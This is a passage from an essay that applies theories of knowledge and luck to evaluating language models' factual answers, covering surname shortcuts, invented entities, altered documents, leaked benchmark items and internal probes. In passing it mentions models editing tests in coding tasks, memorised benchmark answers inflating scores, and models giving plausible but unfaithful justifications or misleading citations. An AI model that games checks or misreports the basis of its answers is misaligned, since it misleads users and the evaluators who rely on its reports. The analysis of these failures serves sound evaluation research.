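| Invented entity or false premise | The question, so that there is no fact to report | Whether the model asserts something anyway |
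| Altered document | The text supplied to the model | Whether the answer follows the text |
| Fact that changed over time | The world, and later the documents | Whether the change reached the model |
| Removal of training documents | The training data | Whether the answer depended on those documents |

### Surnames and contrast pairs

Suppose a model infers birthplaces from surnames. An evaluator asks it about 100 people, 70 of whom were born in the country their surname suggests. The model gets those 70 right, and it gives the same 100 answers however the questions are worded.

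Another model has learned the birthplaces of 70 of these people, regardless of how revealing their names are, and gets the other 30 wrong. It also scores 70 however the question is worded. To tell the two models apart, the evaluator pairs each person whose name is misleading with someone whose similar name suggests the right birthplace, such as a Svensson born in Chicago with a Svensson born in Stockholm. A model passes one of these contrast pairs only if it gets both people right.

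| | Right on 70 helpful names | Right on 30 misleading names | Total | Pairs passed, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers from surnames | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Has learned 70 birthplaces | about 49 | about 21 | 70 | about 15 |

Real models probably do some of both. If a model uses what it has learned when it can and otherwise guesses from the surname, its accuracy on the misleading names estimates the share of birthplaces it has learned. Suppose it gets 12 of those 30 right, or 40%. It has then probably learned about 28 of the other 70 and guessed the remaining 42 correctly from the surname. It would get 82 right in total, about half of them by luck. This assumes that people with misleading names are as well documented as the rest, which an evaluator would need to check.

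The worry about names goes back to some of the earliest tests of what language models know. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, imagine a quiz contestant who correctly says that the actor Jean Marais spoke French, and then says that Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, spoke Italian. The contestant scores 50%, but we doubt that they knew the first answer. BERT, an early model that fills in missing words, gave the same two answers, and for three other French-speaking actors it answered Albanian, Spanish and English.

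Poerner and colleagues then removed questions whose answers could be guessed from a name from LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank test of stored facts. They first deleted those where the name contains the answer, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. This lowered the smaller BERT model's score from 29.2% to 22.3%. Next they had BERT predict a language, city or country from each part of a person's name, and deleted the question if the right answer was among its top three predictions. The score fell only slightly further, to 20.2%.

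Most of the drop came from answers that were literally in the question. But the second filter applied only to questions about people's languages, nationalities, and places of birth and death. Its effect on those questions could be much larger than two points, because the score also averages over many other kinds of fact. The remaining questions don't seem to have been harder in general, since a version of the model that received a learned code for each entity in place of its name fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%.

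Later models can still guess a lot about people from their names. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) describes a method that prompts a language model to recall famous people with similar names. The method's top three guesses included the right nationality 88.5% of the time. This is useful when someone asks for a guess, but it also shows that a model could answer many questions about real people correctly without having learned anything about them.

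Saynova and colleagues' tests with invented people, who have no birthplace, confirm that such guesses can survive rewording. The researchers kept a prediction as an example of a shortcut only if it was among the model's top three in at least five paraphrases, so every example is a fairly stable answer. They still collected 8,352 examples from GPT-2 XL and 9,224 from the larger Llama 2 13B. These totals don't measure how often the models use shortcuts, because they generated the names to find examples.

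### Invented entities and false premises

The easiest way to test how a model answers when a fact is removed is to ask about something that doesn't exist. If a model names the author of a made-up novel, its answer to that kind of question doesn't depend on there being an author.

Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 such terms and names for *PhantomBench* from pieces of real ones. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and fragments of real event names became the "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Because there was no true answer to give, they counted every response other than an abstention as a hallucination.

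Six small open models, tested on the full set, hallucinated 33.4% of the time on questions about what something meant and 16.2% of the time on questions about whether it existed. A model may therefore deny that something exists and, when asked differently, explain what it means. Rates also varied between models, from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

The counting rule is somewhat harsh, because it gives a model no credit for saying something sensible about what "hemophilia lymphoma" would mean, which a reader who had never seen the phrase could do. The rule is more convincing for named festivals or elections, though human raters found invented names of this kind less specific than real ones.

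A low rate can also come from general caution. Jung and Gonen found that models which abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. Pairing each invented item with a real one exposes this caution. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) used the same question for a real title and an invented one, asking "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" and "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" A good model answers the first and abstains on the second, so the pair tests both of Nozick's conditions. A model that abstained on 90% of questions at random would do well on the invented titles but pass only 9% of the pairs.

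Questions with false premises, such as why a country left an alliance it never joined, work in much the same way. According to *MultiHoax* (2025), recent models handle simple cases easily, so evaluators need subtler ones. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites an earlier study of health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly.

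Passing these tests doesn't show that a model's answers about real things are sensitive. The model may only have learned to reject unfamiliar names. It could reject *Starlight Reverie* and still give a Swedish birthplace for a real person named Svensson who was born in Chicago.

### What does the document say, and what is true?

Many experiments change a document and check whether the model's answer changes with it. Whether it should change depends on the question. Suppose an altered encyclopedia page puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model should answer "Rome" if asked where the page places the tower, but if asked where the tower is, it should answer "Paris" and perhaps point out that the page is wrong.

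For questions about what a document says, the evaluator can run Nozick's test directly, because changing the text changes the fact in question. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) uses two copies of a passage that differ in one name, number or date. Both values are invented, so the model can't have learned either one before. The researchers convert each copy into a small set of extra parameters for the model and ask both versions of the model the same question. If the answers differ in the same way as the copies, the answer depends on the passage.

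Models have more trouble following a document that contradicts what they have already learned. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet official-sounding documents with such claims. It reported 66.7% of them faithfully when asked directly but only 10.3% when it reasoned first, often because it treated the document as a parody or thought experiment. That is a failure if the user wanted a summary. Some suspicion would help if the user wanted to know what was true, but the model also doubted correct claims that sounded odd. After reasoning, it faithfully reported only 42.4% of the documents that agreed with what it had learned.

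Older results can mislead for the same reason. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) lists scores of 41.2% for GPT-4-turbo and 73.8% for the much smaller Mistral-7B on FaithEval, a test with altered documents. GPT-4-turbo probably knew more of the original facts and relied on them, so it followed the text less well, but its answers weren't necessarily less accurate about the world.

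Altering the facts can have a very small effect. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models write text from structured data, some of it altered to be false. When Kimi K3 judged the outputs on a five-point scale, those based on altered data scored only 0.05 points lower. The difference was three to four times larger when DeepSeek V4 Pro was the judge, so the measured effect depended partly on which model judged the outputs.

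Asking a model to suppose that something is false is a different test. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a causal premise and asked a yes-or-no question that depended on it. Accuracy was 90% or more when the premise agreed with what the models had learned, and between 60% and 75% when it added something new. When the premise contradicted what they had learned, as in "excessive rain causes desert expansion", accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

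Prompting a model with a counterfactual measures how well it reasons about an imagined world, whereas Nozick's condition is about what the model would have said if it had been trained in that world. A model could reason badly about a France whose capital is Lyon and still have learned "Paris" from reliable documents.

Changing the information a model is given can also show whether its statements depend on that information. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gave models information that was positive, negative or missing, and measured how closely their claims varied with it. The association, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), fell from 0.575 before the models were trained on human feedback to 0.269 afterwards. Multiple-choice questions suggested that the models' beliefs had changed much less than their claims. An evaluator who looks only at a model's statements may therefore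 find them insensitive to the facts even when the model still has the right information.

### Changes in the world and in the training data

An ordinary test comes closest to Nozick's condition when it uses a fact that has actually changed. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back in 2022. If a model trained in 2021 answers "Nur-Sultan" and its successor answers "Astana", the change has reached the answer through documents and training.

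Testing successive models on facts that have changed has two weaknesses. Facts that change tend to be prominent, so the results are weak evidence about obscure ones, and successive models differ in many ways besides the date of their training data. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the new documents or there may have been too few of them compared with the old ones. If the change came after training ended, a model without a search tool could not report it and could at most state how old its information is.

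Removing documents from the training data gives the evaluator more control. The evaluator finds the documents that state a fact, trains a new model without them and asks the question again. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that accuracy fell on questions whose supporting documents they had removed. Saynova and colleagues mention that models are less likely to know facts that rarely occur in their training data, but this correlation is weaker evidence because rare facts may also be harder for other reasons.

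If the model still answers correctly without the documents, it must have had some other basis, perhaps a shortcut or a document the search missed. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) lists facts it calls "absent yet predictable". Many of them are easy to guess from a name, such as the fact that Jean-Baptiste Say's native language was French.

Removing the documents still doesn't quite match Nozick's condition, because if Say had grown up speaking Dutch, the documents would have contained "Dutch" instead of disappearing. A closer test would be to replace "French" with "Dutch" throughout the training data and check whether a model trained on it answers "Dutch", but training a large model for each fact is infeasible. The two-copy design in *Encode Once, Answer Many* does something similar on a small scale by changing what is stored in the model's added parameters.

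A document's presence in the training data also doesn't show that a model used it. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) asked seven older, small models to classify the causal claims in sentences from medical abstracts. The models that had seen half of the sentences in training were no more accurate on those than on newer ones, with differences below 1.5 points. But most of these models were close to chance on both, so they may have been too weak at the task for familiarity to help.

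### Leaked test items

If a benchmark's questions and answers end up in the training data, a model can score well by repeating them. For factual questions, these answers usually aren't lucky, because the answer key would have changed if the facts had been different. If someone else had received the 2010 Rosenblatt Award, for example, SimpleQA's key would have listed that person. A model that learned "Michio Sugeno" from the key is in much the same position as someone who looked it up in a good almanac.

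Mistakes in the answer key are a useful exception. About 3% of SimpleQA's items were faulty, so if 300 items leaked, around nine would be faulty. A model that reproduces those wrong answers must have been following the key, and scoring only for correctness would reward it.

Leaked questions make a benchmark's total score too high an estimate of what else the model knows. Suppose 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have leaked, and a model gets all of those right, along with 40% of the other 700. It scores 58%, but on new questions of the same kind it would score 40%. The score would be 18 points too high even if all 300 leaked answers were safe and sensitive.

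Questions that are supposed to require reasoning need a different test. Nozick's condition 3 can't be applied to 12 × 13, since the product could not have been anything but 156. An evaluator can instead change the 13 to a 14. If the model still outputs 156, it has memorised the item. If it outputs 168, it can probably multiply. A different wrong answer is harder to interpret, since the new problem may be more difficult.

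Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, applied this idea to longer texts. They took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics, wrote 12 questions about each, and made ten versions of each text, replacing the real names, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept the versions coherent, so parts still added up to totals and events stayed in order. The questions had not leaked into the models' training data, but the original facts were almost certainly in it.

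On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, all nine models did significantly worse on the invented versions. The largest drop for any kind of question was 15.7 points. Yet when models failed on an invented version, they rarely gave the answer that was true of the original, so they weren't simply reciting what they had memorised.

Some of the drop may have little to do with memorised answers. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points on the reasoning questions, but it lost just as many on questions that only required finding an answer stated in the text. It also lost 3.3 points on reasoning questions whose answers were the same in both versions. Unfamiliar names and dates seem to make a text harder to work with in general. A lower score on altered items does not by itself show that a model had memorised the originals, so an evaluator should also count how often the model gives the old answer.

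## Virtue reliabilism: was the answer right because of an ability?

Virtue reliabilism is the view that knowledge is belief that is true because of the believer's reliable ability, such as good eyesight or a good memory. Unlike safety and sensitivity, which concern what a model would have answered if things had been different, it concerns how the model came to be right in the actual case. An evaluator who adopted this view would ask whether the model's answer was correct because of its ability to answer such questions.

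### The archer

Ernest Sosa, whose work in the early 1980s began the modern debate, judges beliefs the way he judges shots in archery. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* explains, a shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. Suppose an archer aims well, a gust blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back into the bullseye. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because the archer's skill doesn't explain why it hit.

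A belief succeeds by being true, and for Sosa, knowledge is apt belief, meaning belief that is true because of the believer's ability. Smith reasoned well about the ten coins but was right only because of the coins in his own pocket, so he is like the archer with the two gusts. Sosa applies the same standard to anything with an aim, even a heartbeat, so an evaluator can use it for a model's answers without deciding whether models have intentions.

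A shot can be apt even if it could easily have missed. If a strong wind happened to drop just before the archer shot, the bullseye was still due to skill. Sosa defended a safety condition in 1999 but later accepted that someone can likewise know something even though they might easily have been wrong.

In the 3:16 AM interview *The Virtue Epistemologist*, Sosa also contrasts competitive archery, where archers have very little choice of shot, with hunting, where they must judge which shots to take. A benchmark that requires an answer to every question is like the competition, while one that rewards abstention is more like hunting. A model that barely remembers the answer to an obscure question may answer correctly because of its ability when it should have abstained.

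Greco (2004), in *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief*, argues that to say someone knows something is to give them credit for getting it right. Who gets the credit depends on what best explains the success, which can vary with context. If a tiger wanders into a lobby and people panic, we blame the tiger rather than their fear of tigers, because that fear is normal. Similarly, a user may credit a correct answer to a chatbot and its search tool together, while an engineer comparing two models with the same tool wants to know what each model contributed. Evaluators therefore have to say which system they are testing.

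It is less clear how reliable an ability must be. According to a review of Greco's *Achieving Knowledge* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his example of a skilled person is the baseball player Derek Jeter. We credit Jeter's hits to skill, though even the best hitters fail more often than they succeed. Greco asks more of intellectual abilities, which must produce mostly true beliefs in a given environment. John Turri argues that knowledge doesn't require reliability at all. He found that people attribute knowledge about 80% of the time, whether someone's eyesight or memory is right in 10% or 90% of cases. Turri may be right about how people use the word, but an evaluator who wants dependable answers should still keep Greco's requirement. Otherwise, a model that gets 10% of obscure dates right from a poor memory would earn full credit for those correct answers.

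### Reliable processes and good character

Plain process reliabilism requires only that a belief come from a process that usually produces true ones. In *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard (2012) uses the case of Alvin to show that this isn't enough. Alvin has a brain lesion that makes anyone who has it believe that they have a brain lesion. The process always produces a true belief, but Alvin doesn't know that he has a lesion, because his belief doesn't come from an ability. For Pritchard, an ability must be reliable and fit in with the person's other ways of forming beliefs. A model would be in Alvin's position if a fault in its weights made it report that its weights were faulty. The report would always be true, but it wouldn't show that the model could inspect itself.

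Plain reliabilism also has trouble with the case of the archer and the two gusts. The archer's technique is reliable and the shot hits, but the technique doesn't explain the hit. Virtue reliabilism adds the requirement that the ability explain the success.

In Linda Zagzebski's version of virtue epistemology, the virtues are character traits, such as carefulness and open-mindedness, that involve wanting the truth. *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies one such trait, humility, to language models, treating it as a pattern in their output rather than a psychological trait. An evaluator could measure it by how often a model hedges when it has little evidence. But this would describe the model's general conduct and not show which of its correct answers were lucky, since a model's humility doesn't determine whether a particular answer was a guess.

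### The hidden helper

Pritchard's main example of a safe belief that isn't due to ability involves Temp, who reads the temperature of a room from a thermometer. The thermometer is broken and its readings fluctuate at random, but whenever Temp looks at it, a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room matches the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true and could not easily have been false. Yet Temp doesn't know the temperature, because the readings don't depend on the room's temperature, as they would with a working thermometer.

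The same thing could happen to a model that predicts when parcels will arrive. Suppose the warehouse staff see each prediction and speed up or hold back the parcel to match it. The model will be right however the evaluator words the question. If it had predicted Thursday instead of Tuesday, the parcel would have come on Thursday. To find out whether the model can forecast anything, the evaluator has to hide its predictions from the staff.

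Most factual benchmarks don't have this problem, because a model's answer can't change a fact such as the date of a treaty. The problem arises mainly with predictions and with tasks where the model can change what counts as success, such as a coding task where it can edit the tests.

Pritchard concludes that knowledge requires both safety and ability, and that neither guarantees the other. So even if a model's answers are stable across paraphrases, an evaluator still doesn't know what produced them. Evidence of an ability also doesn't show how easily the model could have answered wrongly.

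### Fake barns and forged pages

Fake barns are a harder case for virtue reliabilism. In the usual version, Henry drives through a county full of fake barns and happens to point at the only real one. Pritchard argues that Henry's belief is true because of his good eyesight, so Sosa has to say that Henry knows it is a barn, even though he doesn't.

This is less obvious than Pritchard suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which non-philosophers overwhelmingly said that people in such cases do know. Some philosophers agree with them. Others deny that Henry's belief is apt, and one way to do so is to use Greco's idea that abilities are relative to an environment, since Henry can recognise barns in most places but not in this county.

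A model with a search tool can end up in Henry's position. Suppose it looks up the maximum dose of a medicine and finds ten pages, nine of which are convincing forgeries that give the wrong dose. It opens one at random, happens to pick the genuine page, and reports the correct dose. It read the page competently, but it had a nine in ten chance of opening a forgery, reading it just as competently, and giving a dangerous answer.

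The model had to choose a page and then read it, and it showed ability only at reading. An evaluator can test its choice of page by repeating the search 100 times with the results in a different order each time. A model that chooses at random will open the genuine page about ten times. If a model opens it 90 times, perhaps because it checks who published each page, its correct answers are due to its ability to choose sources as well as to read them.

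The bank teller who happened to see the robber's face was in a better position because there were no lookalikes around. Finding a good page by chance is harmless only if the model could not easily have opened a misleading one instead. So a model can have the ability to answer medical questions from the ordinary web but lack it on a topic that someone has flooded with forgeries. Its score on a clean collection of pages won't show whether it has that ability for a given topic on the web.

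### Directions from a stranger

Jennifer Lackey objects that people don't deserve credit for everything they know. In one version of Lackey's main example, Morris arrives at the Chicago railway station and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by, who knows the city extremely well, tells him the tower is two blocks east. Morris believes this and now seems to know where the tower is. But the passer-by's knowledge explains why Morris is right better than any ability of Morris's does.

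Sosa replies that Morris deserves partial credit, like a quarterback whose pass becomes a touchdown through the whole team's competence. *Virtue epistemology* (Greco, 2021) describes the idea that such knowledge is sometimes a joint achievement of speaker and hearer. Wayne Riggs doubts that Morris knows, and adds that a success can be attributable to someone who doesn't deserve praise for it.

Lackey rejects these replies and poses a dilemma. If the standard for credit is strict enough to exclude people like Smith, it will also exclude much of what we learn from others. If it is loose enough to include Morris, it will also include Smith.

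The dilemma matters for models because nearly everything they can recall was written by people. If a model's own contribution had to be the main reason for its success, hardly any recalled fact would count as known. Lackey also mentions innate knowledge, for which natural selection would deserve the credit. Training could likewise deserve the credit for the facts it stores in a model.

Riggs's distinction seems the most useful one for an evaluator, who needs to decide only whether the answer came from a working ability to store and retrieve what people have written, not whether the model deserves praise. The evaluator can also test whether the model takes in information selectively, as even Morris did when he chose to ask an adult. For example, the evaluator could supply the same false claim once from an official register and once from an anonymous comment.

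### Five definitions turned into tests

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models and considers how to test each one. Its virtue definition follows Zagzebski, not Sosa.

| Definition | What it requires besides truth | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | Confidence in the fact and everything that follows from it, with no conflicting belief | Ask about the fact and its consequences |
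| Justified true belief | Confidence and a justification | Trace the belief to training text that states it, or check the reasoning for it |
| Knowledge as a basic notion | The fact is in the model's "knowledge bank" | None recommended |
| Virtue | Only truthfulness motivates the belief | Trace the answer to a source, and show that the model can tell the source is reliable or that it used a document known to be reliable |
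| Useful belief | The belief leads to other correct and relevant ones | Ask about relevant consequences, allowing some errors |

In a small example, Fierro and colleagues tested whether Llama 3 8B knew that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. Because these answers conflict, the researchers concluded that it failed the true-belief test. It passed the justification test by giving a correct step-by-step explanation, and the useful-belief test because mammals usually don't lay eggs. The researchers gave no verdict under the virtue definition and described how to test for it as an open question.

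The first verdict seems too harsh. "Mammals don't lay eggs" is a natural generalisation, like "birds fly", and the model's longer explanation included the fact that some mammals do lay eggs. The second seems too generous, because an explanation written on request doesn't show that the original answer was based on it.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated their agreement with informal versions of the definitions on a five-point scale. The virtue definition did best overall, with 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists choosing one of the top two ratings. Justified true belief got 47% and 57%. Among philosophers, 11% said that language models at the time had knowledge and 54% said they didn't, compared with 34% and 31% of computer scientists.

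The respondents were volunteers recruited mainly through mailing lists. Fewer than 40 were computer scientists, so each one accounts for over two percentage points in that group's results. The survey suggests that people from both fields think the source of a belief matters, but it is weak evidence for virtue reliabilism specifically, because the definition came from Zagzebski's account of character.

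### Recall, heuristics and guesswork inside a model

Researchers can try to tell whether an answer came from an ability by examining the process that produced it. Saynova and colleagues collected examples of recall, heuristics and guesswork, and compared what happened inside the models. They classed a prediction as a guess if it was the right kind of thing, such as a city, but did not recur across enough paraphrases of the prompt. To count as recall, a prediction had to be correct and stable, involve no known cue such as a revealing name, and concern a subject with enough Wikipedia readers that the model had probably memorised the fact. They found 1,322 examples of recall in GPT-2 XL, covering 191 facts, and 5,995 in Llama 2 13B, covering 601.

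One method they used is causal tracing. The researcher corrupts the model's internal representation of the subject, say Astrid Lindgren, which makes the original answer less likely. The researcher then restores the uncorrupted values at one point in the network at a time. If restoring a point raises the answer's probability again, that point matters for the answer.

For recalled facts, processing in the middle layers mattered most, which fits earlier work suggesting that models retrieve stored facts there. For heuristics and guesses, late layers at the last token of the prompt were critical. This is good evidence that correct answers that look the same can come from different processes.

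This research does not yet give an evaluator a way to grade single answers. The results are averages over many examples, and the late layers appeared important for both heuristics and guesses. The middle layers also appeared important for ordinary text that states no fact, although a second method, which follows how information moves through the network, did distinguish such text from recall. The researchers could also have mislabeled an answer as recall if the model used a cue that wasn't on their list.

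A cruder test doesn't require access to the model's internals. Fierro and colleagues describe work by Eden Biran and colleagues, who removed critical parts of each question and discarded the facts that the model could still predict. This test would detect a model that answers "London" whenever it reads "was born in", whoever the question is about.

Even a complete account of a model's processing would not settle whether a heuristic counts as an ability. Guessing a person's birthplace from their surname usually gives the right answer, and when it does, the heuristic explains the success. Pritchard raises the same difficulty about a lottery ticket-holder who concludes from the long odds that their ticket has lost. This reasoning seems to explain why they are right, but it doesn't give them knowledge.

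A virtue reliabilist can reply that being able to say where people with a certain name usually come from is different from being able to say where this person was born. That seems correct, but it means an evaluator has to define the ability before testing for it. The heuristic passes if the ability is "answering questions about birthplaces", but fails if the ability is "telling apart people with similar names and different birthplaces".

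### Ranking the answers a model could have given

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure a model's knowledge by how it ranks many possible answers. They pair each correct answer with each incorrect one and calculate the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A share of 1 means that every correct answer outranks every incorrect one.

One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The researchers ranked the candidates by how likely Gemma 2 9B was to write each one, and "BMW" came first with a probability of 0.76. "Volvo" ranked above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so the score was 3/8.

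The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer is correct. The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so it ordered all eight pairs correctly. The model therefore contained information that favoured the right answer, even though it would usually have written "BMW".

The full study covered three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, subjects chosen partly because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if it was missing. The probe, which was trained on other questions, did better than every method based on the models' output probabilities, for every model and subject. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14%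 for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

In those cases, the model is like an able archer who misses. Lucky hits are more likely among the questions where the model produced a correct answer but the probe didn't favour it. The models gave at least one correct answer on 44.3% of the questions, but the probe's top choice among the sampled answers was correct on only 23.7%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the difference, about 21% of the questions, could be due to guessing. A benchmark that happened to record one of those correct samples would award it a full point.

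A high rank shows that the model has relevant information, but it still doesn't prove that the answer came from an ability. The archer with the two gusts also had relevant skill, yet the arrow hit the target by luck. The probe may also pick up information that the model doesn't use when it writes its answer. To show that the model uses this information, researchers would have to change it inside the network and see whether the answer changes.

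The method is also expensive. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of 1,700 questions from three models, about five million answers in total, and had to grade the candidates as well. They used only one wording of each question and did not test larger models because of the cost. An outside evaluator can't run the probe on a model whose developer gives no access to its internal activity.

### Grading reasoning and checking citations

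When a model writes out its reasoning, an evaluator can grade the steps as well as the answer. This would catch some lucky answers, but the AI judges discussed earlier often accepted solutions with a wrong number planted in them. Written reasoning may also leave out what determined the answer. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which the structure of the input biased a model towards wrong answers about facts it knew, and the model could still write plausible justifications for those answers.

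Changing a step in a model's reasoning is more informative than reading it. Suppose a model reasons that a treaty signed in 1848 lasted 12 years and therefore expired in 1860. The evaluator changes 1848 to 1850 and lets the model continue. If the model now answers 1862, its answer depended on the written date. If it answers 1860 without comment, it probably reached the date in some other way. If it points out the change and corrects it, the test is inconclusive, though the correction is a good sign about the model.

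An evaluator can run a similar check on citations. Suppose the model's answer gives 1848 as the date of the treaty and cites a web page. The evaluator repeats the question with the date on the page changed to 1851, and then with the page removed.

| Answer with the altered page | Answer without the page | Likely basis of the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1851 | Another date, or an abstention | The page |
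| 1851 | 1848 | The page, although the model could also have answered from memory |
| 1848 | 1848 | Memory, perhaps with the page as confirmation |

In the last case, the citation may mislead users about where the answer came from. But the answer isn't lucky if the model's memory is reliable on such questions. An evaluator should record a misleading citation as a separate fault.

When a model answers from memory, evaluators have no source page to alter. Fierro and colleagues propose tracing such answers to training documents, then using a probe to test whether the model distinguishes reliable documents from unreliable ones. Evaluators outside the company that built the model seldom have the training data this requires.

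### Right action, wrong explanation

Camilo Chacón Sartori's *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (March 2026) compared how well models acted with how well they explained their actions in two tasks. In one, the models tuned a compiler, which turns source code into instructions a computer can run. In the other, they tuned hyperparameters, the settings that control how a machine-learning model trains.

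In compiler tuning, the models often succeeded while giving the wrong reason, and their success rate was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct diagnosis. In hyperparameter tuning, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it, and the diagnosis rate was 30 points higher. Chacón Sartori relates this difference to how much a model can observe. A compiler's measurements show little about why a change worked, far less than those from a training run.

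The study covers only these two tasks, which differ in many other ways, and Chacón Sartori does not claim that observability causes the reversal. The 95% confidence interval for the 61-point difference between the tasks runs from 33 to 91, so the direction of the difference is much clearer than its size. The scoring may also have affected the result. An explanation counted as correct if the mechanism it named matched the measured changes, so a correct explanation may be hard to confirm where measurements show little.

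Chacón Sartori classes the successes at compiler tuning as lucky, but virtue reliabilists needn't agree. Someone can have a real ability and explain it badly, as people do with recognising faces. Philosophers who think knowledge requires reasons the knower can state or reflect on might not call these successes knowledge, but they could still accept that the successes aren't accidental.

Whether a model's success is an accident depends on its record. Suppose a random choice of compiler settings speeds up 30 programs in 100, and a model's choices speed up 80. If the model chooses well through ability in a fraction *a* of cases and performs at chance in the rest, then *a* + 0.3(1 − *a*) = 0.8, so *a* is about 0.71. About 71 of the 80 successes would then be due to ability and about nine to luck, even if the model's explanations were poor.

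The explanation matters more if it guides the choice. Suppose the model's explanation is always that a certain setting works by speeding up loops, when it actually works by reducing memory use. The evaluator can test the model on programs with few loops but high memory use, and on programs with many loops but low memory use. If the model still chooses the setting only where it helps, it has the ability despite its wrong explanation. If it follows the explanation and chooses wrongly, its earlier successes were lucky, because they depended on programs where the false reason and the real one happened to favour the same setting.

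## Is average accuracy enough? The arguments for and against the distinction

Paraphrases, contrast pairs and altered citations can expose some lucky correct answers, but an evaluator still needs a reason to look for them. The simplest case for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People evaluate a model's truthfulness to find out which of its future answers they can rely on.
2. Luck on test questions does not carry over to future questions.
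3. Tests can detect some of this luck.
4. Evaluations should therefore report it.

Premise 1 leaves out that developers also use evaluations to choose between versions of a model, and researchers use them to track progress. Both uses need only a ranking, and accuracy may rank models much as a test of reliability would. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of AI agents that try to reproduce the results of scientific papers, the agent with the highest average score over five runs also had the most consistent results. But people usually want a ranking because someone will rely on the winner, and how reliable it has to be depends on the use. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works unsupervised.

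Premise 2 is true of individual guesses but not of success rates. A model that guesses right 10% of the time on a test will probably do so in use, and a surname shortcut that works for 95% of people in a test will work for about 95% of similar people. The premise holds only in a narrower form. A lucky guess is weak evidence that the model will answer the same question correctly again, and a shortcut's success is weak evidence that the model will answer correctly when the cue misleads.

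Premise 3 is only that tests detect some luck, so it can be true even if they miss a lot. A more serious worry is that a partial test can mislead. A model that relies on surnames passes every paraphrase, and its high consistency score could make its answers look better founded than they are. Repeated runs do at least catch the most obvious luck. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes running each task five times, because a pass that holds one time in five is "luck recorded as competence". A model that passes a task one time in five has a 20% chance of passing a single run, but only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of passing all five.

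Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow if average accuracy already tells people what they need to know.

### The averaging objection

Suppose a model has some chance of answering each question correctly. A single pass through a benchmark estimates the average of these chances, whether they are all similar or very different. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Its average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 35%. Someone who brings it a random task from the same mix has a 35% chance of success, and doesn't need to know which of its benchmark successes were lucky.

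Good luck on some questions also offsets bad luck on others. For a model with 60% accuracy, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in its score) is about 4.9 percentage points on 100 questions, 1.5 on 1,000 and 0.5 on 10,000. If the error is still too large, the evaluator can ask each question several times and average the scores, which reduces the noise from random variation in the model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, this variation typically adds more noise to the comparison than the choice of questions does.

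The average also doesn't exaggerate how often users will get right answers. If a model guesses at 600 questions and gets 60 right, its users will get right answers to about a tenth of the questions it guesses at. Those answers are as true as the others, so subtracting them from the score would understate how often the model is right.

Luck also makes less difference as models improve. If a model has average accuracy *a*, its strict accuracy over *k* independent tries lies between *aᵏ* and *a*. It is lowest when every question has the same chance of success, and highest when the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. With five tries, a model that averages 60% could have a strict accuracy from 8% to 60%. At an average of 97%, the range is only 86% to 97%. This supports the objection for easy benchmarks, but models are still far from 97% on obscure facts.

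### Two models that both score 60%

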